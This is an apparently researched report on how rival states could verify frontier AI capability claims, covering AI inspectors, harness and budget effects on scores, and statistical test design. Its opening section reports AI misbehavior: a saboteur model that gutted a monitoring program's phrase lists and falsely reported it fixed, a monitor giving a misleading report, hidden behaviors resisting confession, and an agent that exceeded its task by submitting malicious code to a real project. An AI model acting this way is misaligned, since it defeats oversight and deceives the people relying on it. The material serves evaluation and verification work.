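Both sides can read a fixed test line by line, but nobody can read an AI inspector's weights that way. The Prover has to worry that an inspector supplied by the Verifier will invent violations or smuggle out secrets, while the Verifier has to worry that one supplied by the Prover will overlook violations. The models in AuditBench show that this concern is realistic. After the stronger form of training against confession, they admitted to their hidden behavior in response to only 1% to 2% of prompts, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. An inspector with a secret loyalty to one of the parties might be just as hard to expose.

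An AI inspector may also fail even if states aren't colluding. When a user asked one of the saboteur models in the Anthropic experiment to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, the model emptied the program's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the service was fixed. One of the benign models also gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

During an evaluation at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent went beyond its task and submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Staff began to review its activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. This agent was the subject of the test, but an AI inspector would need similar tools, so it would also need a sealed environment and people who could read its logs.

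The parties can reduce how much they have to trust an AI inspector by requiring it to supply the exact inputs that caused any violation it reports. A fixed program then reruns those inputs and checks the result, so an invented violation would fail the check. The parties can't check a clean report this way, because the inspector has no such inputs to supply.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the inspector catches violations. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model breaks the rule, and uses an inspector that catches 56% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of compliant models. An alarm raises the probability of a violation to about 86%, while a clean report lowers it only to about 4.7%. Repeating the audit would help less if the inspector tends to miss the same violations each time.

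To estimate these rates, the two states could prepare a set of models, some with planted violations and some without, and run the inspector on all of them. Anthropic notes that many copies of an agent can start from an identical state, whereas a human team can't repeat a game once it has learned the answer. The rates would still be uncertain, because planted violations may be easier to find than real ones and a corrupt inspector might behave well during the trial.

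Another safeguard is for each side to bring its own inspector and call in a human if the two disagree. In a friendly precedent, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety evaluations on each other's leading public models and published the results. Anthropic found that the exercise improved its testing tools and helped it understand its own models' limitations. But neither company had to expose an unreleased model.

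The states could also have an AI write the test but not decide the verdict. Anthropic built an agent that turns a description of a behavior into a program that measures how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the resulting test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviors. Both sides could read the program before it ran, as with any other fixed test. They could not react during the run, but they could write a better test for the next one.

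### Matching the tester to the claim

The best way to test a claim that a model can do something is to have an inspector search for a success and a fixed program confirm it. In the cyber tasks, the program only has to check the string that the model reports, so it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI found the approach that worked.

For a claim that a model cannot do something, a fixed test can measure the model's score under the agreed conditions, and an inspector can investigate the failures and try other approaches. The experiments with auditing agents provide little evidence about how well an AI inspector would do this, because they mostly concern hidden behavior and missing safeguards rather than hidden skill.

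Fixed tests work best for checking a claim that a new model is no more capable than an old one. The comparison requires treating both models the same way, and an inspector who follows up on surprises will soon treat them differently. If the states still want an inspector, they could allow the same time and compute for each model.

The choice for claims about a model's tendencies depends on how the claim is worded. A fixed test can show whether a model refuses 99% of a given set of requests. If the Prover claims that the model never helps with a cyberattack, the Verifier needs an inspector to search for a counterexample.

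Verifying claims about how a developer built a model depends on the developer's records. A program can add up the declared training compute, but finding some violations requires understanding the data. In one of the attacks that Egler and colleagues studied, only 1% of the training examples were malicious. Their agent caught it after other AI models had summarized the entire dataset in pieces. A person could check a suspicious passage but couldn't read the whole dataset.

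The two states could therefore keep the 200-task score as a fixed test and add an AI inspector that reads the transcripts inside the secure site. The AI inspector couldn't change the score, but it could mark the result as inconclusive and list the transcripts that led it to do so. A human inspector on the site would read those transcripts and decide whether the test had to run again. Since the states presume that a model is over the limit until the test shows otherwise, the Prover couldn't release the model in the meantime. The states would need to cap the number of reruns, or a hostile inspector could block a compliant model forever.

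## Drawing out what the model can do within a fixed budget

If the human inspector orders a rerun of the cyber test, the program will make the same attempts with the same tools and million-token limit. The second score will probably be close to the first, even if the model could do much better with other tools or more tokens. The score depends on the harness and budget as well as the model. The Verifier wants to know what a determined user could get the model to do, so the tester has to look for the harness and budget that work best.

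### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the test tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

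The Standard harness treats every company's models alike. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the model continues from a summary of it, a technique called compaction. On games solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took just over a quarter of the time.

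OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working out each game from scratch. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed a similar jump.

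Many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Astra's 62.7% suits a claim about old and new models, but its 99.9% matters more for a claim that a model cannot do something.

OpenAI wanted its model to do well, so it looked for the fault in the harness and published it. A Prover whose model has to stay below 20% on the cyber tasks has no such motive. If the harness lowers the model's score, the Verifier will have to discover that without the Prover's help.

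### Prompts, tools and longer reasoning

Rewording the instructions is the least expensive change a tester can make. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts on nine benchmarks. They found that on one benchmark, which had an instruction not to guess, some models withheld correct answers because they were uncertain whether they had enough information. To catch such problems, the tester can write several versions of the instructions, try them on practice tasks, and use the best version for the scored tasks.

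The model also needs tools, which for the cyber tasks include at least a command line, a way to write and run programs, and some form of memory. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the patrols. Tools help less on some other tasks. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forecasts about research, such as which papers would attract the most citations. Agents with tools gained a lot on tasks that required exploring evidence, but their gains on more structured predictions were small or inconsistent.

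Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before they act, and the highest setting isn't always the best. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs, though they used models from 2025 and earlier. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". A tester who tried only the two lowest settings would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

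### Repeated attempts and how to choose among them

If a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt is *p*, its chance of failure is 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 20, this comes to 64%. The same model would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

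The formula applies to a single task and gives badly wrong results if the tester uses an average over many tasks. The invented model in the cyber rule has an average success rate of 17.5% per attempt, which the formula converts to 62% of tasks solved after five attempts and 98% after 20. The correct figures are 29% and 37%, because the model never solves 125 of the 200 tasks however often it tries.

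FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

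Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra settled five of the 61 conjectures. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but in only two of four at a third and one of three at each of the last two. It failed in all 172 attempts at the other 56. Astra therefore succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance of success, whatever the conjecture, Astra would have settled about a dozen conjectures.

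Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. If the harness lacks a tool that the task requires, every attempt fails for the same reason, and a thousand failures are no more informative than one. A model may also start with the same wrong idea each time. On a real network, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. But an attacker who passes notes from each failed attempt to the next can do better than the formula predicts.

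Repeated attempts help only a user who can tell which one worked. A hacker can usually tell, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols may not know which to trust. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to each task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. On a medical benchmark, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If the tester counts the best of many answers, the score may overstate what a user without the answer key would get.

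A tester with a fixed number of tokens also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten attempts, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. They didn't make this comparison for cyber tasks. But hacking, like the mathematics problems, takes many steps that depend on one another, so the tester should make sure each attempt is long enough before adding more.

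### Fine-tuning and the time it takes

To elicit an ability by fine-tuning, the tester collects successful solutions to practice tasks, trains a copy of the model on them, and runs that copy on the scored tasks. The boundary between an existing ability and a new one is blurry, but the tester can plot the score against the number of training examples to help tell them apart. A jump after a few dozen examples suggests that the model already had most of the skill, while a slow climb over many thousands looks more like the training taught it.

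All this takes working time as well as compute. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests. Some testers publish a first score before doing this work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that launched with four runs per problem and a limit of a million output tokens each, with experiments in better elicitation still to come.

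### How scores grow with the budget

AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Both older and newer models improved, but those from November 2025 onward made better use of the extra tokens.

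On a curve like this, an evaluation that stops early can miss most of what a model can do. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5% of tasks at two million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over five percentage points.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at other fields. They measured how much six models gained from raising the budget above the largest that published tests typically use.

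| Test | Increase in token limit | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | A few |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
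| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains on the two software tests look small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. The mathematics figure is uncertain because the set contained only 12 problems and the models differed widely. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens barely helping. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the plausible explanation that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. Cyber tasks allow this, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

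These budgets include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The two states would have to specify what their own million-token limit includes, because an agent can read far more tokens than it writes.

A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. In one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens.

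AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the most advanced models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain, because an earlier AISI analysis put the longest task in its cyber suite at 12 hours, so the estimate probably relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The gap between newer and older models also widened as the budget grew. If a rule allows any model that is no more capable than an earlier one, comparing the two only at a small budget would understate the gap and make the rule too lenient.

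### A rule for when to stop

The parties need a rule for when to stop raising the budget. The tester could raise it in steps, plot the score after each one, and stop when the curve is flat or when the next step would cost more than the misusers the parties worry about could afford.

The tester doesn't have to start again for each token limit, because an attempt with a limit of 32 million tokens passes through all the smaller limits. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, and drew the whole curve from those records. The program can also pause at each limit and continue only the attempts that haven't succeeded.

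This shortcut is less reliable if the model can see its remaining budget, because it may pace itself. Adamczewski and Bloom ran into this problem when their harness charged Astra at another model's lower prices. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to more than $540, and the model saw a misleading balance throughout. Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this result, but a higher cap would have raised the official score from two to three.

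"Flat" needs a number. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and regard growth as weak if the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That works out at about 0.3 points per doubling. The invented model from the cyber rule might produce this curve:

| Token limit per attempt | Score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17.5% | |
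| 2 million | 19.5% | 2.0 points |
| 4 million | 21.5% | 2.0 points |
| 8 million | 23.0% | 1.5 points |
| 16 million | 23.8% | 0.8 points |
| 32 million | 24.0% | 0.2 points |

The tester would stop at 32 million tokens. The model complies with the rule at one million tokens but breaks it at four million, so the states should have drawn curves for existing models before setting a limit. They should also make enough attempts to measure a small change. With five attempts at each of the 200 tasks, a gain of 0.2 percentage points is only two extra successes.

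The cyber test would usually end for some other reason before its spending reached what the misuser could afford. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. An ordinary criminal could afford many of those, and more as prices fall. If the misuser is a hostile state, the Verifier will probably run out of money before the misuser would. The tester should then report the last score as a lower bound.

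Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high because few attempts succeed on a tiny budget, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to hopeless attempts. AISI suggests looking for the low point. That is a sensible way to estimate what a typical attack would cost, but that point is too early for a Verifier to stop, because a criminal with one very valuable target may be willing to pay far more per success.

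### Why a flat curve can mislead

When a model's score stops rising as its budget grows, this shows only that more of the same resource no longer helps. Astra scored at least 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at every reasoning setting in one of the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, its score went from 38.6% to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% as the reasoning setting rose from medium to the maximum, and a tester who saw only those results could easily have concluded that the model was levelling off in the sixties.

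A better harness released after the test can also raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, up from an earlier score of 30.16%. The figure is self-reported, and a harness tuned to these games may help much less on other tasks.

Even in a single harness, the curve may stay flat for a while and then rise. A pass-or-fail score for the 20-hour network attack would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. AISI divides that attack into 32 steps and counts how many the model completes, which can show progress long before the first full success. If the model is still completing more steps as the budget grows, the tester shouldn't stop the test.

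The harness may cause the flatness. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. On three of their benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. The model might have got further with a harness that pushed it toward a new approach.

Requiring answers in a particular form can also lower a score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model that finds such a proof but can't write it in Lean scores zero.

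By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The list covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show how much further Astra could have gone. But any state that had used the 3% score to predict which of these problems would stay out of reach would have been wrong within two months.

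The Verifier can reduce the risk by testing the model with several harnesses and using the highest score. The harnesses should include the one that the Prover's engineers or customers use, the best public one, and one that the Verifier's engineers have built for the tasks. These tests still can't cover harnesses that people build later.

### Leaving a safety margin

The usual answer is to set the pass mark below the true limit. To choose the margin, the states can compare what older models scored when they were new with the best scores anyone has since got from them on the same tasks. If later harnesses and larger budgets typically raised scores by up to eight points, a new model would have to score below 12% to satisfy the 20% rule. The invented model, at 17.5%, would no longer pass.

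The evidence so far doesn't support a single right margin. The two settings OpenAI turned on nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If a similar gain were possible on the cyber tasks, the pass mark would have to be about 7%. But that harness had an obvious weakness, and a tester who already uses retained reasoning, compaction and a large budget has less to gain. Past gains could also understate future ones, since AISI finds that newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did.

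A wide margin causes false alarms, and a Prover will object if it has to hold back a harmless model because of a harness that nobody has built. The states could make the margin depend on how good the elicitation is. For example, the model would have to score below 15% if the Prover hands over its best harness and allows fine-tuning, but below 8% if the Prover offers only basic access. That would give the Prover a reason to help the tester find the model's real limit. The Verifier would still have to check that the harness is as good as the one the Prover uses.

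No margin on a 20% rule could cover a jump as large as Astra's 37 points. The clearance should therefore list the harnesses and the largest budget the tester tried, and it should lapse if a new harness raises similar models' scores by more than the margin.

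## Deciding how many tasks and repeats a verdict needs

Besides a safety margin for harnesses that nobody has built yet, the verdict needs an allowance for luck. Because attempts vary, the same model in the same harness could get two different scores on the cyber test. The score also depends on which 200 tasks the states happened to put in the pool. More attempts reduce the first kind of luck and more tasks reduce the second, but both take more compute.

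### The margin around a score

Suppose the 200 tasks are a random sample from a much larger stock of expert cyber tasks, and the model attempts each one once. If its true success rate on the whole stock is *p*, its score on *n* tasks has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With 200 tasks and a true rate of 50%, that margin is about 7 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a benchmark of finance work at construction companies. The planned test set has 569 tasks, to bring the margin down to 4.1 points. The first trial used 40 tasks, so the margin around the best model's 67% was about 15 points.

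The hypothetical model from the cyber rule scores 17.5% on 200 tasks, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. Its true rate on the larger pool of tasks could plausibly be from about 12% to 23%, so the score doesn't yet show that the model is under the 20% limit.

### Where to put the pass mark

A strict pass mark produces more false alarms and a lenient one produces more false passes. Only a more informative test reduces both.

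Suppose the two states accept at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true solve rate is 20%. With 200 tasks, a model then passes only if it solves 30 or fewer (15%). A model with a true rate of 10% would almost always pass. One at 15% would fail nearly half the time, and one at 17.5% about 80% of the time, although both are under the 20% limit.

The states can also choose both error rates first and work out the number of tasks from them. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a limit *p*₀ with a 5% chance of error either way, they need roughly

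*n* = 1.645² × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

For a limit of 20% and a model at 10%, this gives 133 tasks and a pass mark of about 14%. An error rate of 1% either way requires replacing 1.645 with 2.326, which doubles the number of tasks.

| True rate of the compliant model | Tasks needed for 5% error either way | Tasks needed for 1% error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 92 |
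| 10% | 133 | 266 |
| 15% | 620 | 1,240 |
| 17.5% | 2,630 | 5,270 |
| 19% | 17,000 | 34,000 |

A Verifier can therefore clear a weak model quickly, but may never be able to run enough tasks and repeats to reach a clear verdict on a model just under the limit. If the states have already lowered the limit to 12% to allow for better harnesses, the Verifier subtracts the allowance for luck from that 12%.

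The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. Srivastava's 1,014 task descriptions belong to 77 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can probably do others. Suppose the 200 cyber tasks came in 40 groups of five, each built around the same software flaw, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. They would then give only about as much precision as 67 independent tasks.

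### Why repeats don't replace new tasks

For the invented model, repeated attempts give a better estimate of the success rate on the 50 tasks it solves about one time in five. They add nothing on the 25 tasks it always solves or the 125 it never solves. They also can't show whether a different set of 200 tasks would have included more tasks that the model can solve.

With *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the standard error of the average score is

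√((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

where *B* is the variance of the success rate from task to task and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. For this model, *B* is about 0.104 and *W* is 0.040. Going from one attempt per task to five reduces the margin from 5.3 points to 4.6. Spending the same compute on single attempts at 1,000 different tasks would reduce it to 2.4. A tester who treated 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results would also report 2.4 points, about half the true margin.

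Repeats are much more useful if the claim covers only the 200 listed tasks, as it does under the cyber rule. The choice of tasks is then no longer a source of error, and the margin falls from 2.8 points with one attempt per task to 1.2 with five. If a model at the limit is about as erratic as the invented model, one attempt per task would wrongly flag the invented model about 45% of the time, and five attempts would do so about 1% of the time. With five attempts, the states would know that the model keeps the rule as written, but they would have learned little more about how it does on other cyber tasks.

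Real agents also succeed on some tasks much more reliably than on others. In Srivastava's trial, the best model succeeded on 67% of single attempts and solved 38% of the tasks on all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, it would have solved only about 13.5% of the tasks all five times.

The programs that calculate margins should account for variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does this by resampling. The program draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task the same way and recalculates the result. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results gives the uncertainty.

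AISI's estimates for long tasks still depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six every time, but that result is compatible with a success rate of only about 61% on tasks of that length. Rerunning the same six wouldn't change this.

### Ruling out rare successes

If a model's success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*, so a hundred failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3% at 95% confidence.

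To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a success. At a million tokens each, those runs would take 30 times as much compute as five attempts at each of the 200 cyber tasks. If one run succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester would need around 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

The bound applies only to the situation that the runs repeat. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at open mathematical conjectures covered 56 conjectures, or about three attempts each. Three failures on one conjecture can't rule out a success rate of 63% on it, so the 1.7% limit calculated from all 172 attempts doesn't apply to each conjecture. Likewise, 30,000 ordinary requests provide very little evidence about whether a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase.

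### What ten runs of a network attack can show

Some of the most closely watched results from small numbers of runs come from AISI's tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed it in six of ten.

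The table gives exact 95% intervals for these success rates, along with results from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Model and range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |

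Three completions are ample evidence that Mythos Preview could carry out this attack, because a model can't get through 32 steps by guessing. But they give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

The results also don't show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by at least three completions about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed around 40 runs of each version. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version completed it in none of ten. This makes a real improvement more likely, but the difference could still be chance.

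Comparisons between companies face the same difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, while AISI's May article gives three of ten. With either count, GPT-5.5 could be considerably worse than Mythos Preview, equally good, or better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions skeptics who consider the two models equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. Evidence from a range of benchmarks is more useful here than ten runs.

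Suppose a treaty allowed only models that complete The Last Ones in fewer than 20% of attempts. Six completions out of ten would be strong evidence of a violation, since a model at exactly 20% would do that well less than 1% of the time. The same model would complete three or more about 32% of the time, so three completions wouldn't show whether a model was over the limit. If the states presume that a model is over the limit, a ten-run test couldn't clear any model, because even ten failures leave a rate of 26% plausible. It would take 14 failures with no completions to rule out a rate of 20% with the same confidence.

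Counting completed steps gives the tester more information. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April. But the 320 steps in ten runs are not independent results, because a model stuck on step 12 never attempts most of the later ones. All ten runs also take place on the same network, so more runs would provide little evidence about performance on a different network.

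A few runs are enough to show a very large difference. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the counts for the two newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, including 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three times, the chance of all three failures being its own and all 12 successes being GPT-6.2 Astra's would be one in 455 if the models were equally good.

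GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed. In a verification test, the states should agree beforehand on how to count runs that crash or get cut off. Otherwise, a Prover could deliberately crash unfavorable runs to keep them from being counted.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

When a new model and an old one attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help to separate them. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, show how this limits a small test. If two equally good models differ on *m* tasks, the probability that the same model wins all of them is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which first drops below 5% at six tasks. The smallest gap that a test with *n* tasks can establish is therefore 6/*n*.

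For the 200 cyber tasks, the theoretical minimum gap is 3 percentage points. In practice, the gap has to be larger because each model usually wins some tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies analyzed 34 agent runs on 48 software repair tasks, where the theoretical minimum is 12.5 points. They estimated that the true gap would have to be 20.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The leading run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run that cost $34.16, but that wasn't enough to establish that the leader was better.

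If the rule only required that the new model not be *significantly* better, a weak test like this would favor the Prover, who could pass by keeping the test small. The states should instead require evidence that any gap is smaller than an agreed tolerance. On the 48 repair tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies could show that the scores were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of pairs of runs.

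Suppose the two models are equally good overall but differ on 20% of tasks, each doing better on half of those. With a 5% chance of each kind of error, the states would need about 220 tasks to show that the new model is less than 10 points better, and about 870 to show that it is less than 5 points better.

### Stopping early and choosing the tasks

A test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. After each task, the program calculates how likely the results so far would be under two success rates, such as 10% and 20%. It stops when the results are 19 times more likely under one rate than the other, which keeps the chance of error at about 5% whichever rate is true.

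A model that fails every task would pass after 25 tasks. A model that solves 10% of tasks would need about 72 on average, and one that solves 20% would need about 60, compared with 133 for the fixed-length test. A model that solves close to 14.5% would need more than 100 on average and sometimes far more, so the states would also need to set a maximum number of tasks and a rule for what happens when the program reaches it.

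The stopping rule has to be part of the design. If a tester runs an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

Item response theory, which designers of school and professional exams use, saves tasks by taking their difficulty into account. A common version gives the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* as

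1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The tester estimates *a* and *b* from earlier models' results. The information that a task provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, and it is greatest when *P* is one half.

In an adaptive test, the program re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative remaining task. With *a* at 1.5, estimating ability with a standard error of 0.3 would take 20 tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving, or 55 tasks that it has a 10% chance of solving. To check a limit, however, the program should mainly choose tasks that a model *at the limit* would solve about half the time. The saving depends on the difficulty estimates, which may be wrong for a model whose strengths differ from those of earlier models.

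### Predicting results from cheaper evidence

Evaluators can also save compute by leaving out most of the agent tasks and predicting the score from ordinary questions. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks and searched 19 sets of ordinary questions for the questions that best predicted those scores. For each agent benchmark, their program selected 100 questions and fitted a formula that converts the answers into a predicted score. They tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its scores from the other 13.

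The predictions missed the real scores by 3.8 percentage points on average, at well under 1% of the cost of a full evaluation. The average error ranged from 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to 5.8 on GAIA, which tests general assistants. The method correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 84% of the time. The predicted and real overall rankings agreed least on SWE-bench Verified, even though the average error was smallest there.

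An average error of 3.8 points would be large for the cyber rule. A model would need a predicted score below about 12% for the Verifier to be 95% confident that its real score is under 20%. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the method works equally well for cyber tasks, which Song and colleagues didn't test.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) saves compute within each attempt, because the outcome of an agent's run is often clear long before it ends. In one 45-step run, the agent made its only correction to the program at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 finished runs and trained one small classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. Their program stops a run when either classifier is confident enough and records the predicted result.

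With a 95% confidence threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of the steps and changed the agents' scores by 1.1 points on average. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but increased the average change to 4.1 points.

The method was less reliable with a harness that wasn't in its training data. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only 69% of the predicted successes were correct at the threshold Shi and colleagues recommend for this case, compared with 92% of the predicted failures, so they ranked agents on that benchmark using the failure classifier alone. But that classifier's mistakes count successes as failures, so in a test of dangerous abilities they make a dangerous model more likely to pass. When the training data contained no runs by the same model, scores fell by 2.0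 points on average, and by 4.6 for one of the three best agents. A classifier trained on older models may also stop runs early when a newer model would have benefited from a large token budget.

Successive halving helps choose among many candidates. The tester gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with a larger budget for the survivors. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on their 34 software repair runs, whose full cost was $5,400. With about $354, or 6.6% of that cost, it picked an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. Even with a quarter of the full budget, it found the exact best agent only 60.5% of the time. The results also assume that the tester knows the cost of each attempt in advance. Without that knowledge, the method was the cheapest on only four of seven benchmarks,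 instead of winning or tying on all seven.

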